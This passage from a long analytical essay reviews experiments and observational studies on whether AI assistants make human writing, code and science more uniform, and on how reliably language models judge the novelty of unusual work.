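*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) provides the most direct experimental evidence on which culture's conventions an assistant spreads. In the experiment, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote four short texts in English, about a favourite food, a favourite public figure, a favourite festival, and a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. For 65 of them, GPT-4o suggested the next few words as they typed. Its suggestions started out Western. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The suggestions adapted once a text mentioned something Indian.

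AI suggestions raised the average similarity between Indian and American texts from 0.48 to 0.54. To see which group's writing had changed, Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted writers from each country with unassisted writers from the other. Indian texts moved 0.22 standard deviations toward unassisted American writing, and American texts moved 0.12 standard deviations toward unassisted Indian writing. Both shifts are small, and the difference between them could be due to chance. The significance tests also count every pair of texts as a separate observation. The 24 Indians and 29 Americans who wrote without AI yield 2,784 pairs, so the tests overstate how certain the results are.

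A second, more persuasive test used a simple classifier to guess the writer's country from the text. It was right 90.6% of the time when people wrote without AI and 83.5% when they wrote with it. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55% of the time. The email task did not ask about food or festivals, so the suggestions probably changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about.

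The essays on Diwali illustrate this. In one written without AI, the writer worships the goddess Laxmi and lights earthen lamps. One written with AI mentions sweets, gifts, new clothes and "a time for family gatherings". The second essay still describes Diwali, but its description is closer to that of a generic holiday. In the terms of category research, the festival has become a more typical holiday, by a standard that came from the model.

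Evidence that people changed their choice of subject is weaker. Sushi was the favourite food in three essays by Indians who used AI and in none by Indians who didn't. The share of Indians who chose to write about Christmas was almost the same with AI (14%) as without it (13%).

### Pooled results

The meta-analysis *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that people with AI produced more creative work than people without it, by 0.27 standard deviations, but that their ideas were less diverse, by 0.86 standard deviations. The diversity estimate is based on only six experiments from four studies, and it falls to 0.66 without one outlier.

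de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, had far more to work with, 61 estimates from 19 studies. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the pooled effect as 0.33. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.33 means that a randomly chosen assisted work is more like the rest of its group than a randomly chosen unassisted work is about 59% of the time. With no effect this would be 50%, and with Holzner and colleagues' 0.86 it would be 73%. The larger analysis is the better guide, so homogenization in these experiments looks real but modest on average.

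The effect varied by task. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026), an account of the analysis, reports that it was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in looser exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) cites an extreme case, a toy design experiment by Meincke and others in which 94% of the AI-assisted designs overlapped in concept and none of the unassisted ones did. The pooled studies mostly concern text and barely cover music, the source of many examples of category spanning.

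### Supplying ideas or polishing them

Newer experiments vary what the assistant does. In March 2026, Dong and Yakura recruited 644 writers, about half of them non-native speakers of English, for *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026). Each writer came up with four metaphors, such as one for the most boring class they had ever sat through, and explained each in a few words. One group had no AI, a second could use metaphors and explanations from GPT-4o, and a third had to think of each metaphor before GPT-4o suggested explanations for it.

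| Similarity of each metaphor to the rest of its group (lower is more diverse) | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggested explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Dong and Yakura conclude that AI reduces the variety of ideas across people when it supplies the ideas but not when it refines people's own. The design nearly guarantees the second half of that conclusion, because people in the third group wrote their metaphors before they saw any suggestion. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, this group's texts were also more alike than unassisted ones, and at least as alike as those of the group that got ideas. Together with Padmakumar and He's keystroke data, this suggests a simpler rule, that texts become more alike only in the parts the assistant writes.

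Without AI, the non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than the native speakers'. With AI-supplied metaphors, that difference was too small to detect. The change in the gap was within the range of chance, so the experiment does not establish that non-native speakers lost more variety than native speakers did, although Dong and Yakura treat the
 change as a particular harm to the most diverse contributors.

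*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison, based on 4,400 short texts. Half were scientific hypotheses (for example, why the stars might be disappearing one by one), and half were stories of three to five sentences built around three given words. The main assistant was Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. The social dilemma was sharpest when people simply took the assistant's answer, which raised quality and reduced effort the most but also caused the largest drop in collective diversity.

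When the model gave only ideas and people did the writing, the hypotheses were more diverse than those of people working alone, and the stories were slightly less diverse. When people gave the ideas and the model wrote, both the hypotheses and the stories were less diverse. This seems to contradict Dong and Yakura, who attributed the loss of diversity to the AI's ideas. The length of the work may explain the difference. A metaphor is so short that a writer can adopt the idea by copying a few words, but someone who turns an idea into a story still has many more choices to make.

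### When AI ideas widened the range

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, found that the whole pool of people's ideas was more diverse when they saw many AI examples, the opposite of the usual result. Their 844 volunteers, from 48 countries, ranked several example ideas and then thought of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre. In the control condition, all six examples came from earlier participants, so ideas passed down a chain of 20 people. In the other conditions, a few or many of the examples came from ChatGPT. Compared with the control condition, many AI examples increased diversity whether or not they were labelled as AI, but did not make the ideas more creative.

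Different comparison groups probably explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Doshi and Hauser compared assisted writers with people who worked alone, while Ashkinaze and colleagues compared people who saw AI ideas with people who saw one another's. In the control chains, ideas grew more alike with each step because people followed the examples they saw. Showing people many AI ideas stopped this convergence. Writers who work alone don't see one another's ideas, so they don't converge in this way, and an assistant can only add a common influence. The choice of comparison mattered in the same way in the studies of recommenders.

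Ashkinaze and colleagues put more weight on how people encountered the ideas. Their volunteers saw AI ideas in passing, mixed with human ones, and had to come up with their own. In the other experiments, people asked for help or could accept a suggestion by pressing one key. Both explanations are plausible, and testing them separately would require varying the comparison group and the kind of contact independently. Musicians and novelists see one another's work, so the chains are the more realistic model of a culture in that respect.

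Mixing can also raise diversity by simple arithmetic. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a share x of people use an assistant, two works picked at random are both unassisted with probability (1 − x)², both assisted with probability x², and one of each with probability 2x(1 − x). Suppose, with invented numbers, that two unassisted works differ by 0.60 on average, two assisted works by 0.50, and an assisted and an unassisted work by 0.70. Collective diversity is then:

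- 0.60 if nobody uses the assistant,
- 0.63 if a third of people do,
- 0.50 if everybody does.

An assistant could therefore make a culture more diverse while few people use it and less diverse once many do. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, diversity generally fell as use spread, without rising first, when the assistance came from a single model. When it came from five models with a range of assigned personas, several curves peaked at intermediate levels of use. The researchers produced these curves by mixing finished texts in different proportions, so they did not observe a population taking up AI.

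### After the assistant is gone

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 students through a seven-day laboratory experiment and surveyed them again 30 days later. The students were more creative with ChatGPT and lost that advantage without it. Their work remained more alike after they stopped using it, so the loss of variety may not be easy to reverse.

This is the most worrying experimental result for anyone concerned about lock-in, and it rests on very few people. The same four researchers published a journal article on the subject in 2026. Nguyen and colleagues cite it for the finding that homogenization persists, but it is not an independent replication because it comes from the same team. De Rooij and Biskjaer pooled the few studies that gave people a new task after they had used AI, and also found that the similarity carried over. They told Dolan that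 this evidence is preliminary.

Padmakumar and He saw no change in what people typed themselves, but they studied only text written while the assistant was still available. A week of practice might teach people a shared format or set of ideas. De Rooij and Biskjaer liken homogenization to fixation, a long-studied effect in which seeing an example limits what people think of next. If fixation is the cause, new and varied examples might undo the homogenization. The 30-day result doesn't show whether they would, because similarity that persists when nobody intervenes may still be easy to reverse.

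Conventions might also persist because of how models revise. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which all-human or all-AI chains planned, wrote, evaluated and revised stories in turn. People more often removed story elements or changed them substantially, while the AI agents tended to keep existing elements and elaborate on them. A stock plot introduced early would therefore be more likely to survive to the end of an AI chain than of a human one.

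### One prompt and one model

Like the tests of models on their own, these experiments use shared prompts, so they overstate how similar the writing of people with different aims would be. For example, the similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose by 0.06 with AI. If writers chose their own topics, perhaps only one pair in a hundred would share one. Average similarity would then rise by just 0.0006 if AI left all the other pairs unchanged. The true effect could be larger, because an assistant might give texts on different topics the same style or steer people toward the same topics. Experiments that assign the topic cannot detect that steering.

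Most of the experiments also gave everyone in the assisted group the same model. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the mixture of five models and many personas preserved more diversity in most settings. But both the models and the personas varied, so it is unclear how much variety people would gain just by using rival products, which tend to give similar answers.

None of these experiments measured whether works crossed genres, so they can't show whether people converged on standard genres or on the same unusual mixture. An experiment could distinguish the two by letting people write in any genre and asking readers to sort the results into groups they define themselves.

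The participants were mostly online workers or volunteers who spent a few minutes on each text and had no reputation at stake, so they had less reason than a novelist to reject a stock phrase. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and others with 758 management consultants, in which those who handed more of the work to AI and edited less got more generic results. Consultants who were rushed or less interested in the task may have both edited less and cared less about originality, so editing less may not have caused the generic results.

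## Changes observed in real AI use and published work

Unlike most experiments, chat logs and published work cover years of ordinary use, but nobody randomly assigned people to use AI. So researchers have to compare one period with another, or users with non-users, and then rule out other explanations for any differences they find.

### A year of questions to ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues, who proved the theorem about beliefs circulating through an assistant, also looked for signs of that loop in *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a dataset built by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations. They counted 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year, and removed 97,809 that looked like automated use.

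A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, and clustering software arranged the resulting 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad groups nearer the root. Qiu and colleagues then measured how closely related two random concepts from users' messages were. If the tree has T concepts and the smallest branch containing both has s of them, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of T ÷ s) ÷ log T.

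The result is 1 if all pairs are unrelated and 0 if all concepts are identical. The main tests used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion, so they provide little evidence about genres.

Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Diversity across all concepts fell for both models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some increases came from people learning to use the models for more things.

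They also looked for a bend in the trend each time the site switched to a new version of a model. They reasoned that a new version has learned from more recent human data, while most other influences change gradually. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three switches they could test. Two of these results largely held up on other measures. The third was ambiguous, and one measure pointed to a rise.

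The main measure is very sensitive to repetition. If a tree has a million concepts and one pair in a thousand is the same concept twice, with all other pairs unrelated, the average of T ÷ s is about 1,001 and diversity drops from 1 to 0.5. A modest number of people asking about the same election could therefore lower measured diversity a lot. Topic entropy, which is much less sensitive to such repeats, still bent downward at two of the three switches.

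### Changing users or changing minds

A new model version may immediately attract new users or prompt existing ones to try new tasks. Because these changes are sudden, the search for bends in the diversity trend cannot rule them out as an explanation. Qiu and colleagues therefore ran a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users that controlled for each user's identity. Diversity fell after version updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. On the main measure, p was 0.07.

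*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot during 2024. Users' requests became more complex overall, but individuals changed their habits very little. Most of the shift came from new users, and changes in the whole population were about three times as large as changes within individuals. This is a reason to consider changes in who uses an AI tool when interpreting changes in how it is used.

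Hicke and Tomlinson also examined a larger version of WildChat. Between March 2023 and August 2024, requests to generate text rose from 23% to 55% of its conversations, while simple factual queries fell by half. A shift from looking things up to generating text will change which concepts users mention, even if nobody's beliefs change. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat has far too many highly practised users to represent typical chatbot use, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as free of self-selection bias.

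Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The analysis of individual users is the least vulnerable to the objection about newcomers, but it has the weakest statistical support. Even a firm result would concern what people ask a chatbot, which may differ from what they believe or create.

### AI in scientific research

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), later accepted by *Nature*, analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained BERT, an older language model, to recognise from a title and abstract whether a paper used AI. Its labels agreed well with those of human experts, with an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1 (F1 penalises both misses and false alarms). It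 identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. Most of the period predates chatbots, so "AI" here mainly means machine learning for analysing data.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. Much of this gap probably comes from differences between the scientists who take up AI and those who don't. When Hao and colleagues matched scientists with similar early careers, those who adopted AI in their third year had 24% more citations and 10% more papers by their tenth year than those who never adopted it.

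The researchers measured breadth by giving each paper an embedding, drawing 1,000 papers that used AI at random from a discipline, and measuring the distance from their centre to the farthest paper. They did the same for papers without AI and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and AI papers covered a narrower range in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another.

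The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, not a change over time, so it does not establish Hao and colleagues' claim that AI is shrinking the range of topics that science studies. Adding a cluster of AI papers to an otherwise unchanged literature removes no topic from it. Science narrows only if scientists would otherwise have written more wide-ranging papers, and the comparison does not test that. AI papers are also still a small but fast-growing share of the total.

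In reader comments on the blog Programmable Mutter, a Google DeepMind employee raised further objections. AI papers share terms such as "neural network", which could place them closer together in the embedding even if their subjects differ. AI may also suit only some topics, and the detector misses papers that use AI predictions without saying so in the abstract. Hao and colleagues partly answer the objection about topics. They found more AI use where data were abundant, but even among topics with similar amounts of data, AI papers covered a narrower range. The objection about vocabulary remains, and deleting the AI terms from the abstracts before computing the embeddings would test it.

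*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) covered 227 million works across more fields, and separated works that used AI from those that only mentioned it. It also found that AI-based research was concentrated in fewer topics. This makes the difference between AI papers and other papers more credible, but the evidence is again a comparison of the two groups.

The AI system AlphaFold seems to have widened research. In July 2021, scientists gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures it had predicted. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40% relative to the second. Like Leung and Sharkey's study of loans, this study compares how two groups changed over the same period,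 so it is better evidence about causes. But AlphaFold supplied information where it was missing, so the result may not extend to tools that need plentiful data.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that across 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, covering science as a whole, the spread of ideas contracted after ChatGPT's release, while the centre of the literature moved further. If so, variety fell but subject matter kept changing, which doesn't fit the idea of frozen categories. The timing is consistent with an effect of chatbots but doesn't establish one. James Evans co-wrote both this study and Hao and colleagues', so the two are not fully independent.

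Bao and colleagues also asked 26 models for hypotheses about puzzles taken from scientists' papers. Models without a reasoning mode proposed hypotheses similar to one another, but reasoning models' hypotheses were about as varied as the scientists'. In Parikh's one-word census, reasoning made answers more conventional, so its effect seems to depend on the task.

### Posts, papers and code since 2022

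A before-and-after comparison can show that writing changed, by how much and roughly when, but it cannot identify the cause by itself, and the choice of starting date can mislead. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) trained classifiers to guess academic authors' native languages from their English. Accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points over the whole period, so writers with different native languages had become harder to tell apart. But the largest drop came before language models, around the time neural machine translation spread in 2016, and the later drop was not statistically significant. Anyone who compared only the first and last periods would have attributed a mostly earlier change to chatbots.

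Measures of similarity can also mislead because they can depend on text length. An earlier study by Liu found that conservatives' comments on the forum r/AskConservatives became more alike after ChatGPT's release, while liberals' comments on a sister forum changed much less. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined the 6.06 million comments. When they cut long comments to the first 10 words, the average similarity was 0.904. When they kept 150 words of the same comments, it was 0.968, a difference eight times the reported effect.

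The conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Longer comments scored as more similar on this measure, so the conservatives' scores fell for years and then levelled off, which looked like a break in the trend. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the difference between the two groups reappeared. After they corrected for length, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

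They found the reverse problem in 575,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Answers on two technical sites seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT's release, but only because they had become longer. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies of homogenization, 12 of which compared different periods. They could not confirm that any of the 12 had corrected its similarity scores for length. The 12 include studies of online reviews, petitions and admissions essays, and Patel and colleagues' comparison of successive models. Their results may still be right. Doshi and Hauser's randomized experiment with short stories passed the check for length.

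News can also make writing more alike, which could be mistaken for an effect of AI. In the few weeks around 30 major political events in the United States, forum comments became more alike because more people were discussing the same subject. The largest spike in similarity on the liberal forum came in the week of 7 October 2023, which a simple comparison of the years before and after ChatGPT would count as part of the AI era.

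Code makes it easier to separate wording from ideas. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, where competitors work on the same data problem. Many programs need a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes random steps repeatable. Programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Before ChatGPT's release, the share of seeded programs using 42 rose by about 0.3 percentage points a month. Afterwards, by Burtch's regression, it rose by about 1.2 points a month, and it reached 92% in May 2026.

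Burtch then compared the programs within each contest by their literal code, such as variable names, and by embeddings designed to capture what the code does. A negative number in the table means that programs became more alike.

| Change in average distance between programs | Literal code | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Per month after ChatGPT, relative to the earlier trend | −0.0017 | −0.0007 (not significant) |
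| By early 2026, among people who competed before ChatGPT | −0.032 | −0.002 (not significant) |
| For each 10-point rise in a contest's estimated AI share | −0.017 | −0.009 |

The second row helps rule out a changing population as the explanation, which was a problem in the WildChat analysis. The third row links the change to AI use more directly, but it also shows some convergence in approach. In the first row, the margin of error for approach includes a decline as fast as the one for literal code. Burtch's conclusion that approaches stayed diverse has stronger support from another measure, the number of independent ways in which the programs in a contest differ. That number fell for literal code but showed no sign of falling for approach.

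His explanation is that people tell an assistant which method to use and leave the small choices to it. This agrees with Padmakumar and He's keystroke data. If people start to delegate the method too, approaches could converge later. Kaggle competitors also have more reason to differ than someone writing a routine report, because they are rewarded for beating one another.

Prose shows a similar split. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, summarises an analysis of 880,000 texts that found style became more uniform while core content stayed the same. Burtch also describes work by Zhou and Lee on a large digital art platform, where image generators narrowed creative output in some ways and broadened it in others.

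### Counting new categories

None of these studies includes a yearly count of new genres or fields before and after AI tools spread. Such a count would be the most direct evidence on whether categories have stopped changing.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) comes closest to measuring new categories, because one of its measures counts the new phrases that a paper introduces. In a sample of over a million publications, AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for creativity, which combines novelty with citations. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best at combining existing knowledge in new ways, while those that adapted AI to a problem in their own field were more likely to introduce new phrases.

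New combinations resemble category spanning, while new phrases are closer to the creation of a category. But a new phrase may name only a technique, and few become the name of a field. The results that rely on ten years of citations also cannot cover papers written since ChatGPT's release.

A proper count of new categories would have to allow for the time they take to gain recognition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten genres start every year, and that half of them enter databases within three years and the rest within ten. A database from 2026 would then list ten genres that started in 2016 but only five that started in 2023, even though the number starting each year had not changed. Researchers could avoid this by counting only the genres that entered databases within three years of starting.

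They would also need a fixed standard for recognition, such as a minimum number of artists who use the name themselves. Otherwise the count would depend on how platforms make their lists. Spotify's software and analysts could name hundreds of clusters in a year without any musician noticing, and if a company stopped updating its list, music would seem to have stopped changing.

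## Tests of AI as a classifier and judge of unusual work

A new kind of work can become a category only if people encounter it, and organisations increasingly use AI to decide what people see. One reason is that organisations have so much to review. Venture capital firms, for example, consider about 101 opportunities for every deal they close. MIT Solve, a platform that funds ventures with social aims, tested GPT-4 as an aid to the volunteers and staff who screen its applicants. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Kireyev and others built to sort entries to idea contests, using data on 153 contests and over 74,000 submissions. Some AI systems that generate research ideas also use a language model to score the ideas for novelty and discard the weak ones before any researcher sees them.

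If such a model marked down hybrids, it would add a spanning penalty at a stage where mistakes are hard to notice, because rejected work rarely gets a second look. Whether models do this depends on how they classify unusual work and judge its merit.

### Recognising atypical work

Language models are fairly good at telling typical work from atypical work, judging by GPT-4's scores for books and GPT-4o's scores for companies. In the company study, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with average human ratings, so they accounted for about half of the variation in those ratings (0.72² ≈ 0.52).

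A correlation across a whole catalogue is weak evidence of how well a model judges hybrids, though. If 95 of 100 books are ordinary mysteries and romances, a model can score all five hybrids inaccurately and still have a high correlation with human ratings. Human ratings are also a less reliable standard for hybrids, since people disagree most about borderline cases.

A typicality score also does not measure merit. A model that rates a country-rap song as atypical of country has described it correctly. The song is penalised only if somebody ranks it lower because of that score or because of what the model has learned to treat as normal.

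### Labelling by the genres of the time

Categories also change, so a label can be right for one date and wrong for another. Danelski's *Reclaiming the Context of Creative Works* describes a tool that Demetrius Lewis of the University of California, Riverside, and two colleagues built to deal with this. They asked a GPT model to label each work twice, once using its current knowledge and once using only what people would have known in the year of release. Comparing the two sets of labels shows how genres have drifted. For example, Bob Dylan and The Byrds mixed folk with electric rock in the 1960s, and the mixture became its own genre, folk rock. The 1976 film "Carrie" expanded horror by building it around a bullied teenager's puberty.

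Lewis and his colleagues call the error from using modern labels for old work "retrospective bias". It can hide a spanning penalty. If listeners in 1965 heard a record as half folk and half rock, its Simpson's index was 0.5, but a database that now lists it only as folk rock gives it an index of 0. Any poor reviews it got for being a hybrid then count as reviews of a single-genre record, so the measured penalty shrinks.

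The tool is evidence that genre systems change and that a model can reflect the change when prompted. The period labels are harder to trust than the modern ones, because the training data includes decades of later writing about "Carrie" that shouldn't affect them. Comparing these labels with reviews and trade listings from 1976 would show how accurate they are. New work poses the opposite problem, because a model's "current" genres are those in its training data. It may classify the first songs in a new genre under an old one until somebody retrains it or describes the genre in the prompt.

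### Novelty scores that bunch in the middle

Judging novelty is harder than assigning a genre. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) built a benchmark, RINoBench, from 1,381 research ideas in papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022 and 2023. They kept only papers whose reviewers roughly agreed about novelty, then converted the reviewers' ratings to a scale from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel"). Seven language models scored ideas on the same scale after reading a summary of each idea and the titles and abstracts of related papers.

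The models mostly answered 3 or 4, and none gave a 1 to any of the 15 test ideas that deserved it. Yet their reasons were often close to the reviewers'. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) found that scores bunched in the same way in six newer models, although one, Gemini 3 Pro, occasionally recognised ideas at the extremes.

The main measure in both studies is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, shown here out of 100. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the number of test ideas in each category.

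| Method of scoring | Macro-F1 (higher is better) | Average error in points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, the best of the first seven models by macro-F1 | 17.2 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six newer models by macro-F1 | 17.1 | 0.8 |
| Random scores, in the same proportions as the human ones | about 20 | about 1.2 |
| Always answering 3 | 9.6 | 0.86 |

The best models had a lower macro-F1 than random scoring and about the same average error as always answering 3, so their scores carried very little information about what the reviewers thought. Some of the failure may be because the models saw only summaries, while the reviewers had read the whole papers.

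Schopf and colleagues argue that the models internally represent an idea's novelty more accurately than their scores suggest. They let a model reason about an idea, then stop it and read the numbers in its final layer. A simple classifier, trained on 1,104 ideas with human scores, uses the numbers from that layer to predict the idea's novelty category. The model then writes its answer to fit the prediction.

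This improved macro-F1 by an average of 22.30% over the best competing method. That is a relative gain, like a rise from 18 to 22, and the nine models tested this way reached between 20.0 and 25.2. The scores were more evenly spread, but the weakest result, 20.0, is what a model would get by assigning scores at random in the same proportions as humans did. Learning those proportions from the training data could explain much of the improvement.

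The evidence that reasoning produces the hidden judgment is also weak. For four of the nine models, a classifier that used the model's internal numbers at the first token of reasoning scored within one point of one that used them at the end. The method also requires access to these numbers, which companies with closed models don't give to outsiders.

### Verdicts that change with the question

Models do better when the papers differ more clearly in originality. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could separate highly rated ICLR papers that reviewers had praised as original from poorly rated ones that reviewers had criticised as unoriginal. It also compared the first group with ideas generated by a language model. With the study's standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 separated the two groups of human papers with a macro-F1 of 80.5 out of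 100. This figure isn't comparable with those from RINoBench, because the task has only two categories and leaves out everything in between.

The verdicts were very unstable, however. In one test, GPT-5.4 had to choose the more novel of two ideas, one from a paper and one from a language model. The first prompt stated that reviewers at a leading AI conference had found one of the ideas novel and the other not. Removing this lowered the model's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. The ideas had not changed, so whenever the two verdicts differed, at least one was wrong. Rewriting abstracts as short plans with the same content lowered GPT-5.4's macro-F1 by 8.2 points on the set that included generated ideas. The same changes could improve one model's results and worsen another's.

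*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems when AI models judged creativity. When the same model judged the same item three times, its verdicts were consistent only 40% of the time. Models scored stories by people higher on average than stories by language models (2.69 against 2.02 out of 5), but could not tell accepted research papers from rejected ones.

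For research questions, the preference went the other way. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, reconstructed the questions behind 746 computer science papers and had models write new ones from the same background reading. They then compared each original question with the best of five by GPT-5.5, on how non-obvious it was. In a sample of 50 comparisons:

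| Judge | Preferred the machine's question | Preferred the paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Part of this gap comes from picking the best of five machine-made questions. A judge who found all six questions equally good, and gave them slightly different scores at random, would score at least one of the five above the original 83% of the time. Gemini's 82% is therefore weaker evidence of a preference for machine-made questions than it appears. But picking the best of five should have favored the machine-made questions with the experts too, and they still preferred the originals.

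The experts complained that many of the machine-generated questions were narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini directly how closely the questions were tied to their sources, it rated the original questions as less closely tied, by 0.47 to at least 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 3. So a model can detect a fault when asked about it and still not count it against a question's novelty.

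### Why this is not yet a penalty on hybrids

None of these faults is a spanning penalty. A judge that gives every idea a 3 treats hybrids and specialists alike, and a judge whose verdicts change with the wording may make random errors about both. Mid-scale scores could still harm hybrids indirectly, because if unusual combinations are more often either brilliant or worthless, a screener that avoids extreme scores will miss more of the brilliant ones. An equally exceptional specialist would suffer the same harm, since it would come from being exceptional.

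Sternlicht and colleagues' most direct evidence on hybrids is a single case. Without access to other papers, a model judged an idea that combined two concepts to be novel, as the reviewers had. Given papers that presented each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". A judge could make the same mistake with a country-rap song if it compared the song first with country songs and then with rap songs, since each half would be familiar. In another case, a model made the opposite error. It had correctly called an idea "a broad composition of known components", but changed its verdict to novel after reading related papers. The researchers found these cases by looking for wrong verdicts, so the cases can't show which error is more common.

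The standard prompt told models not to credit trivial innovation, which includes straightforward combinations of known methods. Removing this warning made every model worse at comparing human ideas with generated ones, perhaps because language models often produce such combinations. The warning seems useful, but it could also lead a model to reject a good hybrid that looks simple. Sternlicht and colleagues could not have measured this well, because they left out papers whose authors chose none of the conference's listed areas. Those include some of the papers most likely to be misfits.

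A direct test could use pairs of invented job applications that differ only in the disciplines the applicant has published in. One applicant might have ten articles in one discipline and the other five in each of two, with the same number of citations. Researchers would ask several models to judge each application for a post in the first discipline, using dozens of differently worded prompts so that no single wording decided the result. A lower pass rate for the mixed records would be a spanning penalty. Giving the same applications to human panels would show whether the penalty was larger than the one applicants already face. Some applicants would have ten articles in the first discipline and five more in the second, to separate a penalty for mixing disciplines from a demand for work in the right field.

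### When every gatekeeper uses the same model

Even a modest error rate can do a lot of damage if every gatekeeper makes the same errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten publishers has a 30% chance of accepting an unusual novel. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject it is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If they all make the same decision because they rely on the same model with the same instructions, the chance is 70%. The average number of acceptances is three in both cases, so a study of average acceptance rates would not reveal the difference.

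Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan called this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture. They proved in 2021 that employers who all use the same algorithm to rank applicants can make worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgment. When employers judge independently, one may catch a good candidate whom another has missed. In 2022 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a measure that divides the rate at which people are rejected everywhere by the rate expected if the decisions were independent. For the novel, this ratio is 70% ÷ 2.8%, or about 25. In the Bommasani team's experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably scored higher on this measure.

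Different models also make some of the same mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Two gatekeepers using models from different companies would therefore not be fully independent.

In the 50 novelty comparisons by Sinhahajari and colleagues, however, Gemini and DeepSeek gave the same verdict only 52% of the time. They would have agreed about 47% of the time by chance, given how often each chose each answer. Both models leaned toward the machine's questions, but they hardly agreed on which comparisons the machine won. The effect of a change of wording on GPT-5.4 suggests that ten publishers using one model with ten different prompts might also disagree often.

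Such disagreement protects unusual work only against random errors. If every model marked down genre mixtures and cut the novel's chance with each publisher from 30% to 10%, the chance of ten rejections would rise from 3% to 35%, even if the decisions were independent (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). The studies of novelty judging don't establish whether models share a bias against hybrids or make the same random errors when judging them.

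### Learning from past panels

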